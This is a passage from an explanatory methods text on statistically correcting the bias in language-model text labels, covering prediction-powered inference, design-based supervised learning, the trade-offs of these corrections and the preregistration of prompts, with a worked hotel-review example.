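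$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

The second term, called the rectifier, works for numerical scores as well as labels. It removes any bias in the average, including bias from a leading prompt.

Suppose the hotel chain has 10,000 reviews and has people label a random sample of 500, of which 400 are positive and 100 negative. With the framed prompt, the model labels 16 of the positive reviews negative and 26 of the negative ones positive, so it counts 10 too many positives, or 2 percentage points. It labels 82% of the remaining reviews positive, so the corrected estimate of the positive share is 82% − 2% = 80%.

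The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ that of its scores. In the example, the interval is 80% plus or minus 2.6 points. The 500 gold labels alone would give 3.5 points, and the chain would need almost 900 of them to get the same precision without the model.

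The gold labels must be a random sample of the collection. The chain's earlier held-out set had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and on that set the framed prompt overstated the positive share by 11 points. Subtracting 11 from 82 would give 71%, which is worse than no correction. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the mix changes this way, because it uses separate error rates for positive and negative texts. Prediction-powered inference doesn't work under such a change, but it does work when errors vary from one kind of text to another, as long as the random sample includes all kinds.

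Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn against double-dipping, or training a model on the same gold labels that are later used to correct it. This makes the model's errors look smaller than they are and the confidence intervals too narrow. Choosing a prompt because it does well on those labels is a milder form of the same mistake, so the correction needs labels that weren't used to choose the prompt.

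Song and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't always beat gold labels alone. With few gold labels and many unlabelled texts, it helps only if the model's errors vary less than the gold labels themselves do. When half the texts are positive, a model whose errors go equally in both directions can be wrong on up to 25% of them and still help. When 80% are positive, the limit is 16%. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight $\lambda$ for the model's labels, which the method chooses from the data:

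$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{gold}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar f_{\text{gold}}\big)$$

Here $\bar y_{\text{gold}}$ is the average gold label, and the other two terms are the model's average scores on the unlabelled and gold-labelled texts. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's scores.

### Design-based supervised learning

Most studies need more than an average. They ask whether sentiment differs by party, date or price, usually with a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. It replaces each text's label with a corrected value and then runs the ordinary regression on those values:

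$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{q_i}\,(y_i - \hat g_i)$$

$\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the gold label. In the simplest case it is the language model's label, but Egami and colleagues train a small model to predict the gold label from the language model's label and other facts about the text. $R_i$ is 1 if the text has a gold label and 0 if not, and $q_i$ is the probability that the researcher chose the text for gold labelling.

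For the hotel chain, $q$ is 500 out of 10,000, or 0.05. A review without a gold label keeps its prediction. If the model labels a review positive (1) and the annotators label it negative (0), the corrected value is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. This value is far outside the range of 0 to 1 because it stands for 20 such errors, the one the annotators caught and about 19 others in reviews they didn't label. Averaged over many reviews, the corrected values are right for each hotel and each month, even if the model rates some of them too favourably.

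The guarantee holds only if the researcher knows every $q_i$ and none is zero. The researcher can sample more heavily from a small group or from texts where the model is unsure, but can't exclude any kind of text. To keep a text's gold label from influencing its own prediction, Egami and colleagues split the texts into parts and predict each part's labels with a model trained on the other parts.

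They first simulated studies that used uncorrected labels. When the labels were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 40% of repeated studies, instead of the expected 95%. They then estimated how common each label was in existing datasets, using 100 gold labels and Flan-UL2, an open Google model. Three of the tasks are below, with typical errors in percentage points.

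| Task | Model's accuracy | Intervals containing the truth, uncorrected | Intervals containing the truth, corrected | Typical error, gold labels only | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 67.2% | 94.0% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The correction restored the intervals in all three tasks, even for toxicity, where the model was barely better than guessing. But on that task, adding the model's labels to the 100 gold labels reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points. Neither method can fix errors in the gold labels. If annotators saw the model's answers and copied its errors, the correction will treat those errors as the truth.

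### What the corrections cost

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human and model labels. Many researchers would use the human label where one exists and the model's label everywhere else. With 100 human labels among 10,000 texts, 99% of the labels still come from the model, so most of the bias remains. These uncorrected mixtures gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases, compared with about 10% when using 100 human labels alone.

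Design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives considerably. A related method, confidence-driven inference, sends human annotators more of the texts that the model probably mislabelled. With 100 human labels, it brought the false positive rate down to the intended 5%. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixtures.

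Much of this loss of precision is unavoidable. The gold labels limit how precise a corrected estimate can be, however many texts the model has scored. With 100 gold labels split between two groups, and half the texts positive, the gold labels alone can show a significant difference only if the groups differ by about 20 points. Adding corrected labels from a model that is right 90% of the time lowers this to about 12 points. Without correction, the model's labels can make a difference of 2 points look significant even if the groups don't differ.

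Baumann and colleagues found that human labels alone did better on average than the corrections. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk was about 20%. Egami and colleagues had found the reverse on a set of congressional bills. Their method's typical error was 14% smaller than that of gold labels alone, and 31% smaller when the language model's prompt included five examples. However, they measured the size of the error, while Baumann and colleagues counted changed verdicts on significance. Many of Baumann and colleagues' labels were also rare, and they had to adjust the method's settings when there were too few gold labels for it to run. A correction seems most worthwhile when the model is accurate and each label is common among the gold-labelled texts, as is often the case for sentiment.

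### Preregistering the prompt

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before seeing the results. Researchers already do this with hypotheses and statistical tests, and Baumann and colleagues recommend adding the model and its version, the exact prompts and the settings. For a sentiment study, the plan should also cover how to treat unusable answers and how to draw the gold-labelled sample. Baumann and colleagues also recommend reporting every combination of model and prompt tried, and the result of each. Camuffo and colleagues liken trying prompts until one gives the desired result to p-hacking. They want researchers to decide in advance how many prompts, models and repeated runs to use and how to combine the results.

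Asking for agreement between prompts afterwards is a weaker safeguard, because someone who has tried many prompts can look for two that agree. Kotte recommends comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt, which is sensible for an honest researcher. But when Baumann and colleagues required the same false positive from at least two prompts with one of the seven best models, they could still find one for 59.0% of the hypotheses, down from 69.7%.

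Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a prompt by its result, but it does not remove bias in the prompt. A registered prompt that mentions an expected rise in complaints will still push the labels toward complaints. A reader also cannot check whether a researcher tried 20 prompts in private and registered the one that gave the desired result. Researchers can reduce this risk by registering the prompt before collecting the texts, or by developing it on a small set of texts and scoring the rest only after registration.

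Correcting the scores with randomly sampled gold labels reduces what a researcher can gain from such a search. In the hotel chain example, the neutral and framed prompts gave the same positive share after correction, so a dishonest researcher would have gained nothing by choosing between them. With real data, corrected estimates still differ a little by chance, and a researcher could pick the most convenient of 20. The plan should therefore name the prompt even when the scores will be corrected.
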